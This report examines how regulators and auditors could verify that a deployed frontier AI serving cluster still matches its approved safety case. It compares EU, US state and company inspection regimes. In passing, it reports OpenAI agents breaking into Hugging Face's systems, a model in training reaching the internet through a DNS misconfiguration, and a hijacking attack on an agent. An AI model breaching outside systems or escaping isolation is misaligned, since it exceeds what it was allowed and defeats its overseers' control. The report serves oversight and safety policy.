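# Verifying that deployed frontier AI infrastructure still matches its approved safety case

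## What it means for a deployed AI system to match its safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases, and developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have recently begun to. The argument applies to a particular system, including its chips, network links, model versions and safeguards. Once that system is in service, its operators repair it, update it and sometimes make mistakes, so the system answering users in June may differ from the one reviewers studied in January. Verifying that the deployed system matches its safety case means checking for such differences and identifying where they are.

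As of December 2026, no government appears to approve safety cases for frontier AI infrastructure and then inspect running systems against them. The United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, according to *Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The report lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of pre-release safety evidence and of independent verification. In the United States, federal safeguards are voluntary, and bills that would require audits or evaluations before deployment have not yet passed, according to Tam's *United States*, written for the law firm Baker McKenzie.

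Some American states go further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, examines California's approach, which lets companies design and disclose their own risk practices and gives public bodies power to verify their claims. New York will review the safety frameworks that large developers submit under a law taking effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and Illinois adds outside audits. However, a safety framework is a company-wide policy, so reviewing one is not the same as approving the safety case for a single system. Even the newest industry proposal, from OpenAI, stops short of requiring such approval. It would have companies prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, but it leaves enforcement and the role of governments open, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει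 όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. All this evidence is British and American, and the AI rules of the European Union, China and South Korea would need a separate check.

### One claim about one cluster

A serving cluster of 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers might handle 50 million requests a day with one approved model and one approved safety filter. Its safety case might claim that the cluster gives no more than ten answers a day that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The argument would be that the model could give such help, but every request passes through the filter first, and the filter stops nearly all the dangerous ones. The evidence would include test results for the filter, a network diagram showing no way around it, and samples from the logs.

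*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The limit of ten answers a day is an objective. Scope means the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's worked sketch, it covers the model's size and training, who can get an account, and an AI assistant that watches for misuse and alerts staff. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Evidence gathered under one set of conditions doesn't automatically apply under another, so a change in scope can make the argument fail even if nobody has refuted it.

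How much a safety case depends on the installation varies with the type of argument it uses. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses an inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. That argument depends mostly on the model and on anything that might later make it more capable. The safety case for the example cluster treats the model as dangerous and relies on safeguards, so it depends on dozens of settings that an engineer can change in an afternoon. As models grow more capable, developers will find inability harder to argue, and safety cases will depend more on whether the deployed system matches its documentation.

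In the facility, the case for the example cluster depends on:

- the type and number of chips, and the low-level software built into them
- the servers and the cabling between them
- every network link to the outside
- the controls on who can enter the building or log in as an administrator

The rest lies in the serving stack, which is everything between a user's request and the answer: the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), system prompt (its standing instructions), filters, routing, tool access, monitoring and the software that runs them. A change to any of these can make the claim false. A new routing rule might let some requests bypass the filter. A tool that lets the model send email adds an output channel that nobody tested. The filter's test results also apply only to the version and sensitivity setting that were tested.

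The deployed system also includes its staff, since an alert doesn't help if the person on call has left the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that risk arises from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices interact, and warn that an auditor who checks only one component can reach the wrong conclusion about the whole.

### Sound, matching and still safe

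There are three separate questions about the cluster: whether the safety case's argument is sound, whether the running system matches what the reviewers approved, and whether a matching system is still safe as models and threats change. The approved baseline is the recorded list of hardware, software and settings that the approval was based on. Inspectors who compare the cluster with this baseline can answer only the second question.

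The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one request in 100,000, or 500 a day, seeks help with a cyberattack, and the filter stopped 99 percent of such requests in testing. At that rate, five a day would get through, which is within the limit of ten.

Now suppose the testers wrote prompts that were too easy, and real attackers get past the filter one time in ten. The cluster then produces fifty harmful answers a day, even though every chip, file and setting is exactly as approved. A perfect inspection would still pass the cluster, because the flaw was in the safety case's argument from the start.

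Or suppose the tests were good, but six months later a new way of disguising requests spreads online and the filter's success rate falls to 60 percent. The figure then becomes 200 a day, again with no mismatch. A safety case can guard against some of this by including expiry conditions. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus a set amount of further training, after which the developer must write a new case.

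If one of the 1,250 servers bypasses the filter and the load is even, 40,000 requests a day go unfiltered. On average, fewer than one of these is an attempted cyberattack, so the daily total rises from 5 to about 5.4. This is a mismatch, a specific difference between the running system and the approved baseline, but on these numbers the claim still holds. The total stays just under the limit of ten with twelve such servers and exceeds it with thirteen. Around that point the difference becomes a material change, one large enough to undermine a claim in the safety case and so require fresh review. These averages assume that attackers reach servers at random. If attackers learn which address leads to an unfiltered server, one such server is enough to exceed the limit.

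When a deployed system doesn't match its safety case, the evidence, the reviewers' judgement of the argument, and any later judgement that the argument still holds all concern a system that nobody is running. The deployed system may still be safe, and some mismatches improve safety, as when an engineer installs a stricter filter. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and that a finding should lapse automatically when a key assumption fails.

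### Design, baseline, record and running system

A cluster has a design, an approved baseline, an as-built record and a running system, and any two of these can differ. The design describes what the engineers intended, and the approved baseline describes what the reviewers accepted. The as-built record is the document or data file showing what was installed and configured. The running system is the cluster itself, as it now answers users.

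| Pair | How they might disagree in the example cluster |
|---|---|
| Design and approved baseline | Reviewers accept the cluster on condition that the filter also checks outgoing answers. Nobody redraws the design. |
| Design and as-built record | The design shows 1,250 identical servers. The supplier ran short, and installers logged 30 of a newer type. |
| Design and running system | The design gives the model servers no outside connection. A technician's maintenance link is still live. |
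| Approved baseline and as-built record | The baseline lists version 4 of the filter. The installation log shows version 5 since March. |
| Approved baseline and running system | An engineer loosened the filter during an outage and never restored the approved setting. |
| As-built record and running system | The record shows version 5 on every server. Thirteen servers were offline during the update and still run version 4. |

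Strictly speaking, matching means that the running system agrees with the approved baseline. Comparing the baseline with the as-built record is easier, since both are documents, and it catches changes that somebody wrote down. It would miss the loosened filter and the thirteen servers, because the two documents can agree with each other even when the running system differs from both.

Inspectors need to examine the system itself as well as its paperwork. In a walkdown, they tour the site and compare the installed equipment with drawings and lists. This would find the 30 newer servers but would not reveal a filter setting. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and an outsider can check that statement. Compute accounting compares the chip-hours available with the chip-hours logged to find unexplained use. The terms "baseline", "as-built record" and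 "walkdown" come from industrial plants, and using them to inspect frontier AI is still a proposal.

### How a running system drifts

Configuration drift occurs when a running system departs, gradually or suddenly, from its approved baseline. The most common cause is a planned change that nobody records. For example, engineers replace the model with a compressed copy that costs less to run. They test it and find its answers nearly as good, but don't tell whoever keeps the baseline. Everyone has acted in good faith, but the filter's test results are from the model that was replaced.

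Error can also make a running system differ from its design. Frontier AI already has a public example, though it comes from training rather than serving users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt its research systems after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The new perimeters were meant to cut the entire cluster off from the internet. On 20 September a model in training still reached the live internet by exploiting a mistake in the settings for DNS, the service that turns website names into network addresses. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training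 and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. On these accounts, monitoring of the model's behaviour raised the alarm only after the model had used the gap. A routine comparison of live settings with approved ones might have found the mistake earlier, but only if it covered DNS settings.

Deliberate substitution is harder to catch. An operator might serve a cheaper model than the approved one, or switch the filter off at busy hours to save money. An insider might load altered weights. An honest mistake usually leaves traces, such as a log entry that doesn't match the baseline, but someone who swaps a model on purpose has every reason to alter the log as well. Records that the operator controls are therefore weak evidence that no deliberate substitution has occurred. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence for audits of frontier AI companies, called AI Assurance Levels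 (AALs). Only the top grade rules out significant deception by the company, and it is not yet feasible.

### How the idea reached AI, and who approves

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. They spread to other sectors after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older approach of treating a design as safe if it followed set rules. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say they create false assurance, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

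Buhl and colleagues described a process for AI in which the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and decision-makers use it to choose whether to go ahead. They noted that in some settings developers keep updating a case throughout a system's life, but their main example was the decision to deploy. They called the methods for frontier AI early-stage.

Specialists in older industries criticized that emphasis on the moment of release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) hold that a proper safety case should span the whole life of a system, from the start of development to decommissioning. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test flights end without a crash. They warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a rubber stamp, and cite an older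 complaint about "shelf-ware", cases that nobody opens after approval. Most of their criticism concerns neglected work before deployment, and they grant that Buhl and colleagues touched on the later stages. But the principle applies equally after approval, because a case that nobody opens cannot stay accurate when the cluster it describes changes every week.

OpenAI has since taken up the term in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), which says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour its developers want.) OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external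 deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out, so they do not apply to a serving cluster like the one in the example.

The approvers under those guidelines are OpenAI's own senior staff: a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto. 卜's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that someone from another team must look for weaknesses in the case and write a dissenting report, and that auditors must have enough access to check the case's contents. If a new problem such as a security flaw might invalidate the case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect at once. This rule comes close to treating a broken assumption as grounds for stopping, although OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

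By 18 November, OpenAI had said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to the public. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deployment, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Four outside organisations signed agreements in November to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards, but OpenAI keeps the power to approve. The company describes the assessments as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

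## Who may inspect, and under which laws and agreements

An inspector who wants to compare the example cluster with its approved baseline needs either a legal right or an invitation. European law comes closest to giving inspectors that right, but it mostly covers access to documents and the model itself. American state laws mainly require companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Inspectors have gained the most access by invitation. Since October 2026, staff of an outside organisation have worked inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI has signed narrower agreements with four assessors.

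### The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The provider of such a model has to evaluate it, reduce its serious risks, report serious incidents and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. It must also keep its technical documentation up to date, including, where relevant, a description of how the software components fit together. For the example cluster, that description would roughly resemble an as-built record, but it would not list the 1,250 servers.

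The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require access through an API (a connection through which software sends requests to the model) or by other technical means, including access to source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules or refuse access up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

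These articles don't allow the Commission to enter a data centre. EU lawmakers had already granted such a power in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which lets Commission officials enter the premises of very large online platforms and demand explanations of their IT systems and algorithms. For a general-purpose model, the Commission can obtain documents, answers to its questions and access to the model. Its experts could send the example cluster thousands of test requests and read the filter's source code, but they could not open a rack to see which servers run that code.

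Article 75, as adopted in 2024, may be an exception. When the same company makes both a model and a product built on it, such as a chatbot, the article gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks whether goods on sale meet EU rules. Those powers include unannounced inspections and entry to business premises. However, they are for checking that the product meets the Act's requirements, which for an ordinary chatbot are mostly about transparency. They also apply only within the EU, so the AI Office could not use them to inspect a cluster in Texas that serves users in Paris. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so anyone relying on this route should check the current wording of Article 75.

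Most large developers have agreed to follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that sets out how to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Under its safety chapter, a company gives the AI Office a model report when it releases a model with systemic risk. The report describes the model and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, so it serves much the same purpose as a safety case. The company must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident, has materially undermined that explanation. If the company is planning the change itself, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

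No other rule in force for frontier AI comes as close to a duty to report material changes. An operator would probably have to update its report before giving the example cluster's model a tool for sending email. The thirteen servers that bypass the filter are a harder case, because the duty begins only when someone at the company notices them. The AI Office receives the report but doesn't have to approve it, so the baseline remains the company's own account of its system.

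### Periodic audits of high-risk systems

The AI Act has something closer to an approved design in a different area, its rules for high-risk uses of AI. These include certain kinds of biometric identification and use in the safety components of regulated products. Some of these systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to check products before sale.

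Under the Act's own certification procedure, the notified body examines a system's technical documentation and approves the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. It then audits the provider periodically. Its auditors may enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the system, and they may run further tests. The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. Certificates last up to four years for the uses listed in the Act and up to five for regulated products, but the body can suspend or withdraw them sooner.

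A regulator designing inspections for frontier AI could borrow much of the Act's procedure, which combines approved documentation with later audits and a duty to declare changes. But the procedure doesn't cover the example cluster. A chatbot isn't high-risk merely because its model is very capable, and most providers of listed high-risk systems can assess their own compliance. The right of entry covers the places where the provider builds and tests a system, which may be far from the data centre that runs it. The Act also doesn't specify how often "periodic" audits must take place.

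None of these audits is due yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### American states and the company's own framework

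California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. As signed in September 2025, it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and normally every three months they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

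SB 53 doesn't create an inspectorate or give any official the power to switch a model off. A July 2025 draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues explain that the law is light because acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is therefore meant to produce evidence for later, better laws. They present it as a first step and argue that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

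Ziosi and colleagues count the level of detail in a framework among the choices still open. That choice matters a great deal to anyone trying to check a running system. Suppose the operator of the example cluster promises "safeguards proportionate to the risk" in its framework. Thirteen servers could bypass the filter without clearly breaking that promise. If the operator instead promises that every request passes through a filter, one unfiltered server breaks the promise. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company is following its framework, so a precise framework gives the attorney general something to enforce, which unfortunately also gives the company a reason to be vague.

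Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028 and is the first of these state laws to set a fixed audit interval. But the state doesn't approve the design of a company's systems, so the auditor has to work from what the company has published about itself. If the company's published framework promises quarterly tests of the filter and a manager's signature on every change, an auditor who finds four test reports and all the signatures can pass the company without anyone having inspected a server. The act's access terms determine whether an auditor could insist on an inspection, so anyone planning an audit should check them first.

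New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but sets tighter deadlines. As amended, it requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours and puts a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of oversight. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Two further California bills dealt with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither became law in 2025, and the two-year session in which both began ended on 31 August 2026, so each bill is dead unless the governor signed it by the end of September, which can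 be checked in the state's legislative record. In the versions described here, the bills would have helped to decide whom to trust as an inspector but would not have supplied an approved design to inspect against.

A state can also sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that no routine inspector would see, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

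### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

Government specialists already test some deployed products by agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes voluntary arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. Checking a deployed system against its safety case would also require an approved baseline, which CAISI did not need because it was looking for weaknesses.

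On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that let its auditor's contract lapse would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House, but no penalty under the accord. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord.

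### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. "Embedded" means that their staff work inside the company, on its systems. thezvi sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
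- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second, broader assessment of the company's monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to judge the behaviour of trained models.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

All this work concerns models in training and internal use, so it excludes public serving clusters. thezvi also objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Transluce comes closest because its staff may read safety case documentation, but they will use it to judge OpenAI's tests. The scope would have to widen before any assessor compared a running system with its safety case.

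In June 2026 METR was still testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from outside the company. It had API access to the model, including a version without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). That summer METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to study its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents, but that staff accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. An inspector of a live cluster would also have to assess a system that was changing during the inspection.

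The new agreements provide more time, within limits that OpenAI sets. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms in full: six weeks on site from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce can ask for more, OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. It states plainly that this isn't comparable to an employee's access, which is what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. For Apollo, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property, as reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

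The most contentious restriction is on conversations with staff. Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must tell the company before any substantive discussion with others. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help an assessor find blind spots and that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The reply is partly fair, but a lack of standards doesn't explain why the company offered less than its chief executive had already promised. The restriction is a serious obstacle to finding unrecorded changes,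 because the engineer who loosened the example cluster's filter during an outage may be the only person who knows about it.

**Disputes.** If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. Whether to stop a model remains OpenAI's decision.

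**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI reviews the individual assessors that Transluce proposes and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts. Its protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Such rules are needed because the field is small. Conrad Stosz of Transluce helped write Carnegie's report on SB 53, one of his co-writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. thezvi also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

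**Publication.** OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report, and Transluce can say publicly if the removals affected its conclusions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the board committee will receive the full report. Apollo has agreed to similar redactions, though OpenAI may not request one just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms are better than those of the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

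Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. thezvi reports that the stated reason for the firings involved improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration, and suggests that this may make other employees wary of talking to assessors. The three have an obvious grievance, but Transluce's own description of its access supports their main point.

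### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic made a similar commitment in September and has so far gone further. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted content.

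Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may widen SecureBio's access afterwards.

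Even METR may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. These limits may be tolerable for most research on risk, but they are a bigger problem for checking a serving cluster. The evidence for the example cluster includes log samples that contain what users typed, and an inspector who can't read them can't confirm that the filter works as well on real requests as it did in testing. Without knowing the architecture, the inspector would also find it harder to tell whether engineers had swapped the approved model for a compressed copy. A regulator could let inspectors read the log samples, with users' identities removed, on a machine that stays in the building.

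The access was also hard to get. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

### The regimes compared

In the table below, "stop" means the power to make a company take a model or system out of use, not to fine or criticize the company.

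| Regime | Who inspects | What they may see | What they compare it with | How often | Who can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Office or experts it appoints | Documents, answers, source code, the model through an API | The Act's duties on providers | No fixed interval | The Commission, within the EU market |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, by reading reports | Model reports and updates | The company's own case that the risks are acceptable | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions, and after material changes | The Commission, using its powers under the Act |
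| EU notified bodies, from December 2027 | An authorised certification body | Documentation, design and test premises, the system itself | Documentation and procedures that the body has approved | "Periodic" | The body can withdraw the certificate |
| California SB 53 | No routine inspector | Published frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | The company's framework | Companies review frameworks yearly and normally send risk summaries every three months | No official under the act; the attorney general can seek penalties |
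| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A state office, by reading filings | Frameworks and incident reports | The company's framework | Companies review frameworks yearly | No approval to withdraw; the state can seek penalties |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor | Depends on the access terms in the act | The company's framework | Yearly | No approval to withdraw |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | What the company agrees to | The company's safety controls | No enforceable interval | The company |
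| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Apollo, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | Selected models, tests, records and staff | Specific claims about models and monitoring | Pilots, two of them lasting six weeks and four months | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six METR employees | Most internal systems, but no customer data or model architecture | Anthropic's account of its risks | Continuing since October 2026 | Anthropic |

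The certification bodies are the only inspectors in the table who would check a system against documentation approved by someone outside the company, and their audits haven't begun. The inspectors with the deepest access to frontier AI companies depend on the companies' consent.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

If a government approved the example cluster's baseline and wanted it checked every year, it could send its own inspectors or license private firms. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, favours licensing. Under his proposal, the government would set the outcomes that AI systems must achieve and license independent verification organisations to test for them. Developers could choose to join, and those that passed would gain partial protection from lawsuits. Freedman argues that this would separate the technical facts from political decisions about what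 to force companies to do. Competition should also push the verifiers to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that performed poorly.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that the developer, as the paying customer, will choose the quickest and cheapest verifier. He compares the scheme to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an analyst refused the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. Those agencies had government certification too, but the risk of losing it was remote compared with the immediate risk of losing customers. Scholl adds that auditors often face light penalties even after a disaster, as when the accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000. Some of an AI company's customers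 might also prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

Freedman's strongest answer is that a verifier that loses its licence loses its whole business. This threat would be more convincing if the government retested a sample of each verifier's work, so that it caught a lenient firm within months instead of after a crisis. Another remedy is to assign verifiers to companies at random. Scholl thinks this would work against the competition that is supposed to make the scheme innovative, and he may be right about research into new tests. Comparing a cluster with a list is more routine. A file either matches its approved version or it doesn't, so a lenient auditor has less room for generous judgement, but can still save the client money by checking 10 servers instead of 200. Random assignment removes the reward for doing so with little harm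 to innovation, so it looks like the better choice for this kind of inspection.

Refusing payment is a partial solution. METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation takes no compensation for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and tokens, the units they use to bill for model use. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, and OpenAI covers only the computing costs, equipment and workspace. An assessor with no fee at stake has less to lose from a harsh report, but it may still lose its access, and Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators.

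Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its largest partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, tests those criteria. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. An evaluator that invests that much in a joint effort has a strong interest in keeping its partner happy, whatever the contract provides. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. A levy on developers, collected and spent by a public body, would stop the auditor's income from depending on the client's goodwill, but none of these laws or agreements sets one up for frontier AI.

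### Regulating the company or the design

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise a different problem. They argue that a law should apply to large AI developers as companies, whatever models they happen to be running. Their main target is the use of technical thresholds to decide which models a law covers. California's failed bill of 2024, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As computing became cheaper, critics objected, that line would take in more and more ordinary models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use something like a company's annual spending on AI research to decide whether the law applies, and would then regulate its procedures and activities as a whole. They point out that American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their risky products change quickly. (Ball has since joined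 OpenAI, a company that such a law would cover.)

A parts list written into a statute would be obsolete before the first inspection, because the example cluster changes every week. The law can instead require the company to keep an approved baseline, date each version and get approval for material changes. Inspectors can then check the system against the version in force on the day they arrive. This fits within the proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan, who accept that some rules about particular models belong inside a broader system of company regulation.

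Their argument also supports a wide baseline. They observe that an AI system's abilities and risks come increasingly from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it.

Regulators might wrongly treat company-based regulation as a reason to inspect only the company. Auditors could find that the operator of the example cluster has a sensible procedure for updating its filter, trained staff and a complete file of approvals, even though thirteen servers that were offline on the night of the update still run the old version. To find those servers, a company-level audit has to include inspecting a sample of the machines.

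## Turning an approved safety case into a list of things to check

Inspectors need something more specific than a safety case to compare a server with. The claim that "all requests are filtered" may depend on a dozen settings that aren't in the safety case. Before an inspection, someone has to turn the safety case into a list of conditions that the system either meets or doesn't. No regulator appears to require such a list for frontier AI, but the United States requires one for new nuclear reactors, and an AI regulator could borrow most of the method.

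### From a claim to a check

The work starts with marking every claim in the safety case that a change to the hardware, network or software could make false. In the example cluster, the limit of ten harmful answers a day depends on three such claims:

- Every request passes through the filter.
- The filter stops 99 percent of dangerous requests.
- The cluster handles 50 million requests a day, about 500 of them dangerous.

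The next step is to identify what each claim depends on. The first depends on the routing rules and on the copy of the filter on each of the 1,250 servers, and the second on the filter's version and sensitivity setting. The third depends on how many people use the service and for what. If traffic doubled and the share of dangerous requests stayed the same, ten dangerous requests a day would get through. The cluster would be at its limit even though every machine was still as approved. An engineer who built the list from an equipment inventory would leave out usage.

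Each claim then needs an acceptance condition specific enough that two inspectors with the same evidence would agree on whether it is met. "Adequate filtering" is too vague. The threshold should come from the safety case's arithmetic. The total stays at or below ten as long as the filter stops at least 98 percent of dangerous requests, so a condition of 99 percent lets the operator investigate a decline while the claim still holds. For routing, the condition should be zero unfiltered servers, because the margin of twelve holds only if attackers reach servers at random.

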